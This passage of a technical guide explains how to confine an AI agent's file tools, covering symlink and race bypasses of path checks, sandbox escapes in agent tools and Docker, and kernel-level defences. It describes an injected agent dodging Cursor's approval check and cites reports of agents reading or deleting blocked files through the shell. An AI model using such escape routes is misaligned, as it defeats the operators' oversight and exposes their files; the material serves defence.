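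If the archive for job 42 contained a link `latest` pointing to `/home/operator/notes.txt`, `realpath` would return the path of the operator's file, and the server would raise an "access denied" error. The handler would catch that error and check the link's parent, `/work/42`, which is an allowed directory. The server would then return `/work/42/latest` as safe, and opening that path would open the operator's notes.

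To fix this, the handler must treat only the "file not found" error as a sign of a new file. The parent directory check would still let a dangling link through. The function in the previous subsection raises its own exception type, `OutsideWorkspace`, so code that handles missing files is less likely to catch a refusal by accident.

The published records differ on which release in the older numbering first contained the fixes. For the link flaw, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.3 and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4. For the prefix flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives 0.6.4, while the MCP project's own advisory, *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), lists 0.6.3 as patched but advises users to install 0.6.4. All four records list release 2025.7.1 as fixed, so an operator can avoid the uncertainty by requiring that version or a later one.

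The server now compares paths with the allowed directory plus a separator, which stops the prefix flaw but has caused trouble with Windows network paths. According to a discussion of a fix proposed by the GitHub user Christian-Sidak, such a path can already end in a separator, and the server adds another. No ordinary path matches the result, so the server refuses access to files that the user has allowed, but it doesn't expose any others.

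### Testing every path, and against the right directory

A correct test gives little protection if the tool applies it to only some of the paths it opens. Miggo describes another server, fast-filesystem-mcp, that checked every request but normalised the path only as text, so symbolic links inside the allowed directory could lead outside it.

Eve (2026) describes a flaw in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*. The server's reading tool had a working test for links and refused a direct request for a file behind one. Its search tool tested only the directory where the search began, then followed links in the subdirectories and returned text from the same file. Eve, a self-described "automated security researcher", reports confirming this by building and running the server, and had received no reply from the maintainer. Eve also reports that the current Filesystem server resolves and tests every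 entry it encounters during a search.

A harness can also test a path against the wrong directory. Git records the history of a project's files, and Anthropic's MCP server for Git had a tool that could turn any directory into a Git repository. Huang and colleagues explain that the tool never checked whether the directory was inside the user's workspace (CVE-2025-68143). Once a directory of private keys had become a repository, other tools could read the keys without leaving it, so a check against the repository's directory would have passed. The maintainers removed the tool that created repositories in version 2025.9.25.

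The same server's `git_add` tool passed its list of files to a library that did not check whether they were inside the repository. The tool could therefore copy an outside file into Git's records, where another tool could display it (CVE-2026-27735). Version 2026.1.14 passes the list to the Git program, which refuses such paths. A harness that passes paths to a library should test them first, unless the library is known to do so.

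### Extracting an archive safely

An extractor has to run the containment test on each entry just before writing it. For example, the archive for job 42 might contain a symbolic link `reports` that points to `/work/41`, another customer's directory, followed by a file called `reports/june.csv`. If the extractor tests all the names in advance, both pass because `reports` does not exist yet. It then creates the link and writes `june.csv` into the other customer's directory.

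Links caused nearly all the trouble in Python's `tarfile` module. An extractor that accepts only ordinary files and directories avoids it and needs just a few lines, which can use the function from above:

```python
import os, shutil, tarfile

def extract(archive, workspace):
    with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
        for entry in tar:
            if not (entry.isfile() or entry.isdir()):
                raise OutsideWorkspace(entry.name)
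            target = resolve_inside(workspace, entry.name)
            if entry.isdir():
                os.makedirs(target, exist_ok=True)
                continue
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with tar.extractfile(entry) as source, open(target, "xb") as out:
                shutil.copyfileobj(source, out)
```

The check on each entry's type rejects symbolic links, hard links and device files. Opening a file in mode `"xb"` fails if the name already exists, so one entry cannot overwrite another or write through a link. The code ignores the owners and permissions recorded in the archive, so new files get the defaults of the account that runs it. Extraction should start in an empty directory that no other process can change. The code does not limit the size of the unpacked data, so it needs the size cap described in a later section.

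Some archives, such as copies of a whole Linux system, don't work without links. For these, the extractor also has to test where each link leads, starting from the place where it will create the link. An up-to-date standard library is a better choice for this than new code.

Python's `zipfile` module instead removes leading slashes and `..` parts from names, so an entry called `../43/sales.csv` becomes `43/sales.csv` inside the destination. This is safe, but it hides a sign that somebody has tampered with the archive. For uploads from strangers, an operator will usually want to reject the whole archive.

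### Different names for the same file

On some systems, two paths that differ as text can lead to the same file even without a link. Most Macs and Windows machines ignore letter case in filenames, so `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` are the same file. Linux normally treats them as two files.

The code editor Cursor asks for the user's approval before its agent changes certain sensitive files, including `.cursor/mcp.json`, which lists the MCP servers that Cursor should start. According to MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the check for these files was case-sensitive even on case-insensitive filesystems (CVE-2025-59944). An agent following injected instructions could change the capitalization of the path, write to the file without approval, and make Cursor run the attacker's code. Version 1.7 fixed this.

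A related flaw affected Cursor on Windows until version 2.0 (CVE-2025-64108). NTFS, the usual Windows filesystem, can give a file a short name in addition to its long one, so `Quarterly report.txt` might also open as `QUARTE~1.TXT`. Windows also drops dots and spaces at the end of a name. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-64108* attributes the flaw to Cursor comparing such alternative names without first converting them to a common form. SentinelOne labels its description AI-generated, so the details of the cause are less certain than the affected versions.

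Accented letters cause a similar problem. Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, can represent the `é` in `café.csv` as one character or as an `e` followed by a separate accent. The two forms look identical on screen. macOS treats them as the same filename, while Linux usually allows both files in the same directory.

Cursor's check compared a path with a list of protected files, so an unexpected spelling made a protected file look like an ordinary one. In a containment test, an unexpected spelling usually makes the harness refuse a harmless request. The `realpath` algorithm traced in the previous section keeps each name as the caller spelled it, so on a disk that ignores letter case, `/Work/42/sales.csv` would fail the comparison with `/work/42` even though the file is inside the workspace.

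Starting from the file's directory, the harness goes up one level at a time and uses Python's `samefile` to check whether it has reached the workspace. This compares the directories themselves, so the filesystem's own rules determine which names are equivalent. It is more reliable than converting both paths to lower case, which on Linux would treat `/work/Job` and `/work/job` as one workspace when they may belong to two customers.

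### Allowing one tree or denying listed files

A containment test is a kind of allow rule, which permits access to one directory tree and refuses everything else, whereas a deny rule permits everything except the files on a list. Claude Code lets users write deny rules for its file tools, and these rules failed twice in the same way.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes how Claude Code ignored symbolic links when it checked deny rules, so the agent could open a denied file through a link. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120. NVD's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), published four months after the GitLab record, describes the same kind of failure in versions before 2.1.7. For example, the agent could read `/etc/passwd` through a link to it, even if a rule denied access to that file.

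These cases support allow rules less directly than they may appear to, because the Filesystem server used an allow rule and a link defeated that as well. Both kinds of rule need a canonical path, and a programmer can get either wrong. A hard link inside the workspace also passes both.

The stronger argument for allow rules is that a forgotten entry blocks access instead of exposing a file. The author of a deny list has to think of every sensitive file on the machine, including those that other programs will create later, and the check has to recognise every spelling of their names. If the author misses a file or a spelling, the agent can read the file, possibly without anyone noticing. If the author of an allow rule forgets a directory, the agent's task fails with an error message, and the user can add the directory.

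The main objection to a strict workspace rule is that real work needs files outside the workspace. A Python script needs the interpreter and its libraries. A build may need a compiler, a shared package cache and the user's Git settings. If the rule keeps interrupting such work, users will be tempted to allow access to their whole home directory, which also contains their keys. *MCP-38* lists such broad grants among the common causes of exposure.

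It is better to allow several directory trees with different rights. In their tests, Huang and colleagues let each tool write in its working directory but only read its program files, libraries and the parts of the system that it needed. They counted a case as confirmed only if a legitimate request still succeeded under these rules and an attempt to reach a file outside the allowed directories failed. The 150 confirmed cases show that such rules can be effective, but not how often they would interrupt ordinary work. The researchers also did not measure how accurately their software chose the directories to allow.

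How much work an allow rule takes depends on the job. Job 42 reads one archive and writes a summary, so the workspace and a read-only copy of Python are probably enough. On a developer's laptop, the list of allowed paths will be longer and will change with each project.

Deny rules are still useful for exceptions inside an allowed tree. Cursor's `mcp.json` can be in the project that the agent is supposed to edit, so a containment test would accept changes to it. The same applies to other project files that programs run automatically, such as Git's hook scripts. Where possible, the harness should keep such files outside the workspace or make them read-only. If it has to rely on a deny rule, it should compare the files' identities as well as their names, so that a link or a different spelling can't get around the rule.

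## Races between checking a path and opening it

A containment test reflects the state of the disk when the test runs, but the harness opens the file a little later. In a check-to-use race, another process changes where the path leads between the test and the open. Security researchers call this TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use".

Suppose the agent in job 42 has run a script that left a background process running. The agent then asks the harness's file-writing tool to save its results to `/work/42/out`, an ordinary file.

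| Step | Process | Action | Where `/work/42/out` now leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | Calls `realpath`, which returns `/work/42/out` | the file in the workspace |
| 2 | Harness | Compares the result with `/work/42` and accepts it | the file in the workspace |
| 3 | Background process | Replaces `out` with a symbolic link | `/home/operator/notes.txt` |
| 4 | Harness | Opens `/work/42/out` and writes the results | `/home/operator/notes.txt` |

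The harness has overwritten the operator's notes, even though its check was correct. The background process may not have had permission to change that file itself, but the harness runs with the operator's permissions and followed the link.

### The odds of winning the race

The gap between steps 2 and 4 may last only microseconds, so a single attempt usually fails. If the link appears too early, `realpath` resolves it and the harness refuses the request, and if it appears too late, the harness has already opened the right file. But the background process can keep swapping the file and the link, and it gets another chance each time the harness opens something.

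Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 tries, 63% for 1,000, and 99.995% for 10,000.

An agent will rarely make 10,000 tool calls, but a single search through a large directory tree can open that many files. Real attempts are also not fully independent, and an attacker who learns from failures can improve the timing. Shortening the gap between the check and the open therefore only delays a determined attacker.

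### When a realpath check is enough

The case for relying on `realpath` has four premises:

1. `realpath` correctly reports where the path leads when the function runs.
2. That location is inside the workspace.
3. The harness opens the path that `realpath` returned.
4. Nobody changes the directories on that path before the harness opens it.

If all four hold, the file the harness opens is in the workspace, except in the hard link and mount cases described earlier. Careful programming can secure the first three. The fourth depends on what other processes do, and in job 42 the untrusted code is allowed to change its own workspace. It can't replace `/work`, which belongs to the operator, but it can replace anything below `/work/42`.

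The fourth premise does hold once all the code's processes have ended. If the operator collects the summary after that point in job 42, none of its processes can swap a file for a link. Any links the job left behind stay where they are, so `realpath` can resolve them reliably. The operator has to stop the whole container, because programs started from the agent's shell may still be running after the shell ends. The operator also has to make sure that no other job can write to the same directory.

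The premise also holds while the harness unpacks the archive into an empty directory before the agent starts. Neil (2025) similarly writes in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that, in the programming language Go, checking a path in advance can be sufficient when attackers have no access to the local filesystem. An agent's file tools usually run during a job, when that condition does not hold.

### Links followed by a program outside the sandbox

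The race matters most when the process that opens the file has more rights than the one that made the link. Docker, a program for running containers, had such a flaw in `docker cp`, which copies files between a container and the host machine. Docker's background service does the copying and normally runs as root, the account with unrestricted rights.

Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2018-15664*, explains that Docker resolved the path as a process inside the container would see it, passed the result around as text, and opened it a little later. If a process in the container put a link into the path before Docker opened it, Docker followed that link on the host as root, so an attacker could read or write any file on the host. Another developer, Tõnis Tiigi, had raised the possibility earlier, but they thought then that the window was too small to exploit.

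Sarai's test program kept swapping a directory with a link while a script ran `docker cp` repeatedly. In 10 seconds, 2 copies came from the host and 334 from the container, so the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time. An engineer who ran the same script for Red Hat's *CVE-2018-15664 docker* (2019) got a success rate of about 1%.

An attacker needed very few tries to write to the host. Docker unpacked incoming files after a `chroot`, which should have confined the operation, but the new root was the destination's parent directory, which the attacker controlled. Once a symbolic link had redirected the `chroot`, Docker unpacked the files on the host.

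Red Hat lowered its severity rating to moderate because the attacker has to wait for somebody to run `docker cp`, perhaps several times. That reasoning is weaker for an agent service that automatically copies files in and out of running containers, since each copy gives the attacker another chance.

Docker's developers merged a fix in June 2019. Red Hat's engineers warned at the time that any code that used one of several path functions, including `GetResourcePath`, might have the same weakness. Two more races in `docker cp` came to light in 2026, both while Docker was preparing a container's mounts:

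- According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41568*, Docker resolved a mount's destination with `GetResourcePath`, then created the destination if it was missing. A process that won the race between these steps could create empty files or directories anywhere on the host.
- Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-42306* covers the next step, between creating the destination and attaching the mount. A link placed there could redirect the mount to a host path and so potentially overwrite host files.

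OSV's *CVE-2026-42306* (2026) lists Docker Engine 29.5.1 as the version that fixes the redirected mount. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41767* states that containers without volume mounts are not affected, and advises against using `docker cp` with untrusted containers that are running.

Claude Code had a related flaw that did not depend on precise timing (CVE-2026-39861). Its shell commands ran in a sandbox, but the main program, which also wrote files, ran outside it. According to the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), a sandboxed command could create a link to a location outside the workspace. When Claude Code later wrote to a path that passed through the link, it wrote to that location without asking the user. The attack needed both processes because neither could get a file written outside the workspace by itself. An attacker would normally have needed prompt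 injection to make the agent run the command that created the link.

GitHub published the entry in its advisory database on 21 April 2026, and version 2.1.64 of Claude Code contains the fix. A correct containment test just before the write would have caught a link that was already in place, but not one that appeared after the test.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a later escape involving Git worktrees, which are additional working copies of a repository. Claude Code allowed a worktree named `.git`, the name Git reserves for its own records. Using links and a program that Git runs to detect changed files, a malicious repository could overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the sandbox.

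The same danger exists for any program that handles the workspace from outside, such as a backup job or a script that collects results. Such a program may run long after the agent has finished and may have no containment test at all.

### Letting the kernel confine the lookup

To remove the race, the harness has to look up the path only once. It opens `/work/42` before the untrusted code starts and keeps the directory handle. The handle refers to the directory itself, so it stays valid even if somebody renames the directory or puts a link in its place.

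The system call `openat` opens a path relative to such a handle. By default it does not confine the lookup, because it accepts absolute paths, `..` and links that lead outside. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which takes extra rules that the kernel applies to every component during the lookup. If the lookup succeeds, the kernel returns an open reference to the file it reached. The harness reads or writes through that reference, so later changes to the names on the disk do not affect which file it uses.

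In C, a harness could open `out` for reading like this:

```c
int workspace = open("/work/42", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC);

struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDONLY | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
};
int file = syscall(SYS_openat2, workspace, "out", &how, sizeof(how));
```

The code uses `syscall` because the GNU C library has no function of its own for `openat2`. A real program must also check both results for errors. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes these rules for the lookup:

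| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses any lookup that leaves the starting directory |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the starting directory as `/` for this lookup |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses every symbolic link, wherever it leads |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Refuses the special links in `/proc` that lead straight to a file or directory |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross a mount point, including a bind mount |

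`RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently also block the special links in `/proc`, but the manual warns that this may change and recommends setting `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly. Unlike `openat`, which ignores unknown flags, `openat2` fails when it receives one, so a program can't lose one of these protections unnoticed on an older kernel.

`openat2` only opens and creates files. To delete or rename a file, or to create a directory, the harness can open the parent directory with `openat2` and pass that handle and the final name to `unlinkat`, `renameat` or `mkdirat`. These calls do not follow a link at the final name, provided the name contains no slash. The harness must also reject `.` and `..` as final names. To change a file's permissions, it can open the file and call `fchmod` on the handle.

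### RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT compared

The two main flags treat an attempt to leave the workspace differently. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail with the error `EXDEV`. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` reinterprets the path as though the workspace were the whole disk, much like a `chroot` that lasts for one call. With `/work/42` as the starting directory, they give these results:

| Requested path | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` |
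|---|---|---|
| `reports/../sales.csv`, where `reports` is an ordinary directory | opens `/work/42/sales.csv` | opens `/work/42/sales.csv` |
| `../43/sales.csv` | refuses | looks for `/work/42/43/sales.csv` |
| `../42/sales.csv` | refuses | looks for `/work/42/42/sales.csv` |
| `latest`, a link to `reports/june.csv` | opens `/work/42/reports/june.csv` | opens `/work/42/reports/june.csv` |
| `pw`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | refuses | looks for `/work/42/etc/passwd` |
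| `self`, a link to `/work/42/sales.csv` | refuses | looks for `/work/42/work/42/sales.csv` |

The containment test in the previous section accepted `../42/sales.csv` because it checked only the path's final location. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects this path because the lookup leaves the workspace before returning to it. It also rejects every absolute symlink, even one whose target is inside the workspace.

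`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is the better choice for the file tools in job 42 because an attempted escape produces an error that the harness can log, while `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` might silently create or change a different file. However, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` also blocks some harmless links. For example, a Python virtual environment often contains an absolute link to the interpreter, which the tools could not open.

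`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits a program that works on a container's whole filesystem from outside, as `docker cp` does. Such a program needs an absolute link to `/usr/bin/python3`, for example, to resolve to the file inside the container.

### The retry error

With either flag, `openat2` can also fail with `EAGAIN` if the kernel could not confirm that a `..` had stayed inside the permitted directory. Neil describes the kind of race that causes this. A program opens a path such as `a/b/c/../../etc/passwd`, and after the lookup reaches `c`, an attacker moves `c` up one level into `a`. The two `..` components then lead to the parent of `a` instead of to `a` itself.

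The caller can try again, but the attacker can keep moving directories. *cap-std-ext 5.1.2*, an extension of a Rust library discussed below, retries without limit, and a comment in its code describes the main library's four attempts as arbitrary. A low limit could make a legitimate request fail on a busy disk, but that does less harm than unlimited retries, which could let the untrusted code stall the harness. The harness should therefore refuse the request after a few attempts and never fall back on an ordinary `open`.

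### What O_NOFOLLOW leaves unguarded

An older flag, `O_NOFOLLOW`, makes an open fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. It would have stopped the race over `/work/42/out` in the timeline. But if the agent asked for `/work/42/reports/june.csv`, the background process could replace `reports` with a link, and the kernel would follow it because `reports` is not the last component.

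On a system without `openat2`, a program can still use `O_NOFOLLOW` safely by opening one component at a time. It opens `reports` relative to the workspace's handle with the flag set, then opens `june.csv` the same way relative to the handle for `reports`. If a component is a symbolic link, the program reads the link's target path and processes its components in the same way. For `..`, it returns to the previous directory's handle, but refuses to go above the workspace.

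If a path ends in a slash, the kernel follows a link at the last name despite `O_NOFOLLOW`. If the last name is a link and the flag is combined with `O_PATH`, which opens a reference to a location without opening the contents, the call returns a handle to the link itself instead of an error.

A June 2026 record in GCVE's database describes a flaw of this kind in KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on container clusters. One function obtained such a handle safely, but later functions used it through `/proc/self/fd` with system calls that follow links, so the kernel followed the link.

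### Libraries that do the work

Sarai wrote a Go library, *filepath-securejoin*, whose original function `SecureJoin` resolves a path inside a given directory and returns the result as text. Its documentation now calls that design "fundamentally unsafe" against attackers who can change the path before the caller uses it. The newer functions use `openat2` with `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` where the kernel supports it and include protection against a manipulated `/proc`. Some of these functions come from libpathrs, a library for safe path handling on Linux, and the documentation recommends moving to it once it has a stable release.

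Go 1.24 added its own solution, `os.Root`, to the standard library. Neil explains that on Unix an `os.Root` holds a directory handle and performs its operations relative to it. It follows links that stay inside the directory but, according to the documentation (Go, 2024), refuses absolute links, so it behaves much like `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. It also works on Windows, where the open handle prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the directory. `os.Root` can take much longer than the ordinary functions to open paths with many components.

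Researchers have since found at least four ways around it:

| Flaw | Made public | Cause | What an attacker could reach | Race needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22873 | May 2025 | A name ending in `../` opened the parent directory | The parent directory itself, but no files in it | no |
| CVE-2026-27139 | March 2026 | Directory listings looked up file details by full path | Details of outside files, such as size | yes |
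| CVE-2026-32282 | April 2026 | Linux ignored a flag against following links | Permissions of outside files | yes |
| CVE-2026-39822 | July 2026 | A slash after a link's name made the kernel follow it | Contents of outside files, for reading and writing | no |

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-22873* describes the mildest of these flaws. The directory-listing flaw, announced on the oss-sec mailing list, occurred because Go fell back on a path after the directory was already open. Go now uses a call that works from the handle. The permissions flaw was in `Root.Chmod`. *Go 1.26.2 and Go 1.25.9 are released with 10 security fixes*, an announcement by Go's developers forwarded by Coopersmith (2026), explains that the function first checked for a link leading outside the root, so an attacker had to insert the link between the check and the permission change.

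The July flaw was the most serious, because a link already in the directory could trigger it whenever somebody opened the link's name with a trailing slash. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) gives `root.Open("symlink/")` as an example. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* lists Go 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 as the fixed releases and offers no workaround. Since Go programs normally contain their own copy of the standard library, the operator also has to rebuild or replace each affected program.

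The Rust library cap-std has a `Dir` type that likewise represents an open directory. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the library uses `openat2` on Linux 5.6 and later and an equivalent flag on FreeBSD 13 and later. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Cap-Std package* lists one flaw, from 2024, in which the library failed to recognise some reserved device names on Windows.

Wasmtime, a Rust program that runs WebAssembly code in a sandbox, had a more serious problem in 2026. RustSec rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 in *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes*. Tests for any of these libraries should include paths and symlinks that end in a slash.

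These libraries protect only the program that uses them. The documentation of *cap-std 0.1.0* warns that the library is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code, which could call unprotected functions instead. In job 42, such a library can protect the harness's own file tools, but it has no effect on a script the agent runs.

### Hard links, mounts and special files

Neither `RESOLVE_BENEATH` nor `realpath` stops hard links. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0188* (2026) records a case in Wasmtime where hard links and renames bypassed the file permissions set for a directory.

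The harness can inspect the file after opening it and refuse it if it has more than one name. It must do this before changing anything, so it can't open the file with `O_TRUNC`, which empties an existing file on opening. This check would also block some legitimate files, because some package managers use hard links to save space. A separate volume for each job makes the check unnecessary.

The operator has to decide whether a lookup may cross mounts. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` keeps a lookup on one mount, but it would also block the shared package cache at `/work/42/cache`. `os.Root` does not restrict mounts because, according to Neil, the library defends only against things that ordinary users can create, such as symbolic links.

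According to its documentation, `os.Root` also doesn't protect against access to special files in `/proc` or device files. Even inside the workspace, opening a named pipe (a special file that passes data between processes) for reading can block the harness until another process opens it for writing. The harness should open unknown files in non-blocking mode and check that they are ordinary files before it reads them.

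### Harnesses that cannot use directory handles

Nearly all modern operating systems can open a file relative to a directory handle, but some programming environments do not provide this function. Neil points out that the file functions of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, have no equivalent of `openat`, so even `os.Root` is still vulnerable to these races when Go code runs there. Many agent tools, including the MCP Filesystem server, are Node.js programs.

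A Node.js harness could hand its file operations to a small helper program written in Go, Rust or C. The harness could also pause all of the job's processes while it checks and opens each path, but this would slow the job and would fail if the harness missed a process.

Another solution is to run the file tool inside the sandbox, under the same restrictions as the agent's shell commands. A link can then lead the tool only to files that the untrusted code could already reach, so winning the race gives the attacker no additional access. The untrusted code may interfere with the tool and make it return false contents, but it could have written false contents to the workspace anyway. The harness still has to treat everything the tool returns as untrusted and keep the tool's program file where the job can't modify it.

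## Limits set by the operating system: visible files and process privileges

The containment test and `openat2` protect only the files that the harness opens, not those that a shell command or script opens directly. Agents bypass these protections even without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents that read, overwrote or deleted a file through the shell after a built-in tool had blocked access to it.

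The kernel therefore has to enforce the boundary. Every process the command starts must inherit the restriction and be unable to lift it. Linux can use mount namespaces or Landlock to limit which files a process can access, and macOS can use Seatbelt. The process also has to lose the privileges that would let it undo those limits.

### A private view of the filesystem

A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own list of mounts. According to the Linux manual page *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace begins with a copy of its creator's list, so creating one hides nothing at first. The launcher has to replace the mounts and stop later changes from spreading. Most modern Linux systems mark mounts as shared. If the copies keep that marking, a volume the operator attaches for job 43 could also appear in job 42's namespace. Marking the copies as private prevents this.

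Bubblewrap is a small sandboxing program for Linux, which Claude Code uses there. As Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* explains, it starts with an empty root directory held in memory and adds only what its options name. For job 42, the view could grow like this:

| Option | What job 42 can see afterwards |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | An empty `/` |
| `--ro-bind /usr /usr` | Python, the shell and their libraries, all read-only |
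| `--proc /proc` and `--dev /dev` | Process information and basic devices such as `/dev/null` |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | An empty scratch directory in memory |
| `--bind /work/42 /work/42` | The workspace, readable and writable |

Bubblewrap creates the missing parent directory `/work`, so that directory contains only `42`. If the script opens `../41/sales.csv`, the lookup fails because `/work` contains no `41`. A link from the archive to `/home/operator/notes.txt` also fails to resolve, because that path does not exist inside the sandbox.

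The order of the options matters because adding `--tmpfs /work` at the end would cover the workspace with an empty directory. The root directory in memory stays writable, so a script could create its own `/work/41`, save results there without an error, and lose them when the job ends. A final `--remount-ro /` makes the root read-only without changing the mounts beneath it.

A process might try to escape these mounts by creating another namespace in which it has more rights. The kernel locks the mounts that the new namespace inherits, so the process can't make a read-only one writable or remove one that covers a file. An operator can therefore hide a password file in a project by mounting `/dev/null` over it.

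However, if a program outside the sandbox deletes or replaces the hidden file, the kernel also removes the mount covering it, and the code inside sees any replacement. Many text editors save a file by replacing it, so an ordinary edit could expose the passwords. It is safer to keep them out of the workspace.

### Why chroot alone is weaker

`chroot` also changes what a process finds at `/`, and operators sometimes use it as a sandbox. *chroot(2)* warns against this because the call changes one part of path resolution and does nothing else.

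A process can escape `chroot` because of how the kernel handles `..`. The kernel stops climbing only when the lookup reaches the process's root directory, so a process whose working directory is outside that root can keep climbing. `chroot` does not change the working directory, so a careless launcher can leave a process outside its new root. A process with root privileges can also put itself outside by calling `chroot` again. An unprivileged process can escape if someone moves its working directory out of the root directory's tree.

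In the view that bubblewrap builds, the host's root directory isn't mounted, so there is nothing above the new root to climb to.

With either method, a process that inherits an open handle to `/home/operator` can still use it, even if the process can no longer reach that directory by path. The harness has to close such handles before it starts the agent's command. Opening a file with the `O_CLOEXEC` flag, as in the earlier `openat2` example, makes its handle close automatically when the process executes another program.

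### Landlock: rules attached to directories

Landlock leaves the view of the filesystem unchanged and adds a further permission check. It has been part of Linux since version 5.13, although an administrator may have to enable it, and any program can use it to restrict itself. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, documents the procedure. For job 42, the launcher would do the following just before it starts the agent's command:

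1. List the kinds of access to control, such as reading, writing, creating and deleting files. The kernel will deny each of these unless a rule allows it, while nearly everything left off the list stays permitted.
2. Open `/usr` and add a rule that allows reading and running files beneath it.
3. Open `/work/42` and add a rule that allows reading, writing, creating and deleting beneath it.
4. Set `no_new_privs`, a flag explained below.
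5. Apply the rules to itself and start the command.

A rule refers to an open directory, so replacing the directory's name with a link does not redirect the rule. Child processes inherit the rules and can add restrictions but never remove any.

Within a single Landlock ruleset, a process can access a file if any rule on the file or one of its parent directories grants that access. Landlock therefore can't allow writing throughout `/work/42` except in `/work/42/.git/hooks`, which holds the Git hook scripts. A read-only bind mount over that directory can block those writes. An operator who uses both has to set up the mounts before applying Landlock, because a process under Landlock's file restrictions can't change mounts.

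Landlock does not control `stat` or `chmod`, which matters for untrusted code. A script that can't read the operator's SSH key can still learn the file's size and date. If the job runs under the operator's own account, the script could also change the key's permissions so that other accounts can read it. Running the job under a separate account prevents the permission change.

Landlock's protection also depends on the kernel version. The first two versions of Landlock could not restrict truncation, so a script with only read access under Landlock could still empty a file if the ordinary permissions allowed it. Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach, in which a program applies whatever protection the kernel supports, and the example code continues even if Landlock is missing. That is reasonable for limiting the damage from a program's own bugs, but a launcher for untrusted code should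 require a minimum Landlock version and refuse to start without it.

### Seatbelt: profiles on macOS

On macOS, a process can confine itself and its children with a Seatbelt policy, which lists the resources they may use. The Chromium browser project uses this mechanism and distinguishes it from the App Sandbox for programs in Apple's store. The policies are written in a language based on Scheme that Apple does not officially document, so Chromium's design document, by kerrnel and rsesek, includes a short description for other engineers.

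A simplified profile for job 42's files on a Mac could look like this:

```scheme
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-fork process-exec)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/usr") (subpath "/System/Library"))
(allow file-read* file-write* (subpath (param "WORKSPACE")))
```

The profile denies everything it does not allow. `subpath` covers a directory and everything beneath it. The launcher supplies the value of `WORKSPACE` when it starts the program. Python would probably need a few more permissions to run.

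Seatbelt checks the resolved path. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so Anthropic tells users to allow `/private/tmp`. The kernel compares the path with the profile on each access, so a rule can also protect files that do not exist yet.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that wraps a whole program in Seatbelt or bubblewrap, forbids writing to Git's hooks and to some other files that programs load automatically. On macOS, the ban also covers repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files only once, at launch, so if the agent then clones a repository into the workspace, it can write to that repository's hooks, and Git may later run them outside the sandbox.

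Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command that starts a program under a Seatbelt profile, but it still works. gastown.dev's *macos sandbox exec* offers a plausible guess that Apple will keep the underlying mechanism because its own services depend on it.

### Absent files and refused files

A script in job 42 that tries to open `/work/41/sales.csv` fails under all three mechanisms, but it learns different things:

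| Mechanism | Result | Can the script find out that the file exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | Absent: "No such file or directory" | No |
| Landlock | Refused: "Permission denied" | Yes, with `stat` |
| Seatbelt | Refused: "Operation not permitted" | Yes, if the profile allows it to read file details |

Seatbelt profiles often let a process read file metadata. One of Chromium's profiles allows this across the whole disk so that `realpath` works. Without that permission, existing files can appear missing, according to Mintlify's *seatbelt sandboxer*.

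Hiding a file protects confidentiality better than refusing access to it, because a name such as `/work/41/redundancies.csv` may itself be sensitive. But a hidden file can mislead an agent, which might create a substitute or report that the customer forgot to upload something. A program that can't find its settings may silently use the defaults. A refusal makes it clearer that a rule stopped the access.

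Other customers' files should be absent from job 42. The operator can prevent most of the confusion by telling the agent which directories it has.

Zhong and colleagues object that all these mechanisms require access to be decided in advance. Bubblewrap must start a new sandbox to show another path, and Landlock can't relax a rule while the process runs. Unlike Zhong and colleagues' own YoloFS, neither can pause an unexpected access while the user decides whether to allow it. This hardly affects job 42, which only reads an archive and writes a summary. It is a bigger problem for a developer's agent, whose next task may need a compiler or settings file that nobody thought to allow.

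### Privileges that would undo the limits

Untrusted code should run under an ordinary user account, because root can ignore most file permissions. Each job should have its own account. If jobs 41 and 42 shared one, file permissions would not separate them, and only the mounts would keep their files apart. Bubblewrap can show the code a different user ID, but on the host the processes still belong to the account that started bubblewrap, so the launcher has to switch to the job's account before starting it.

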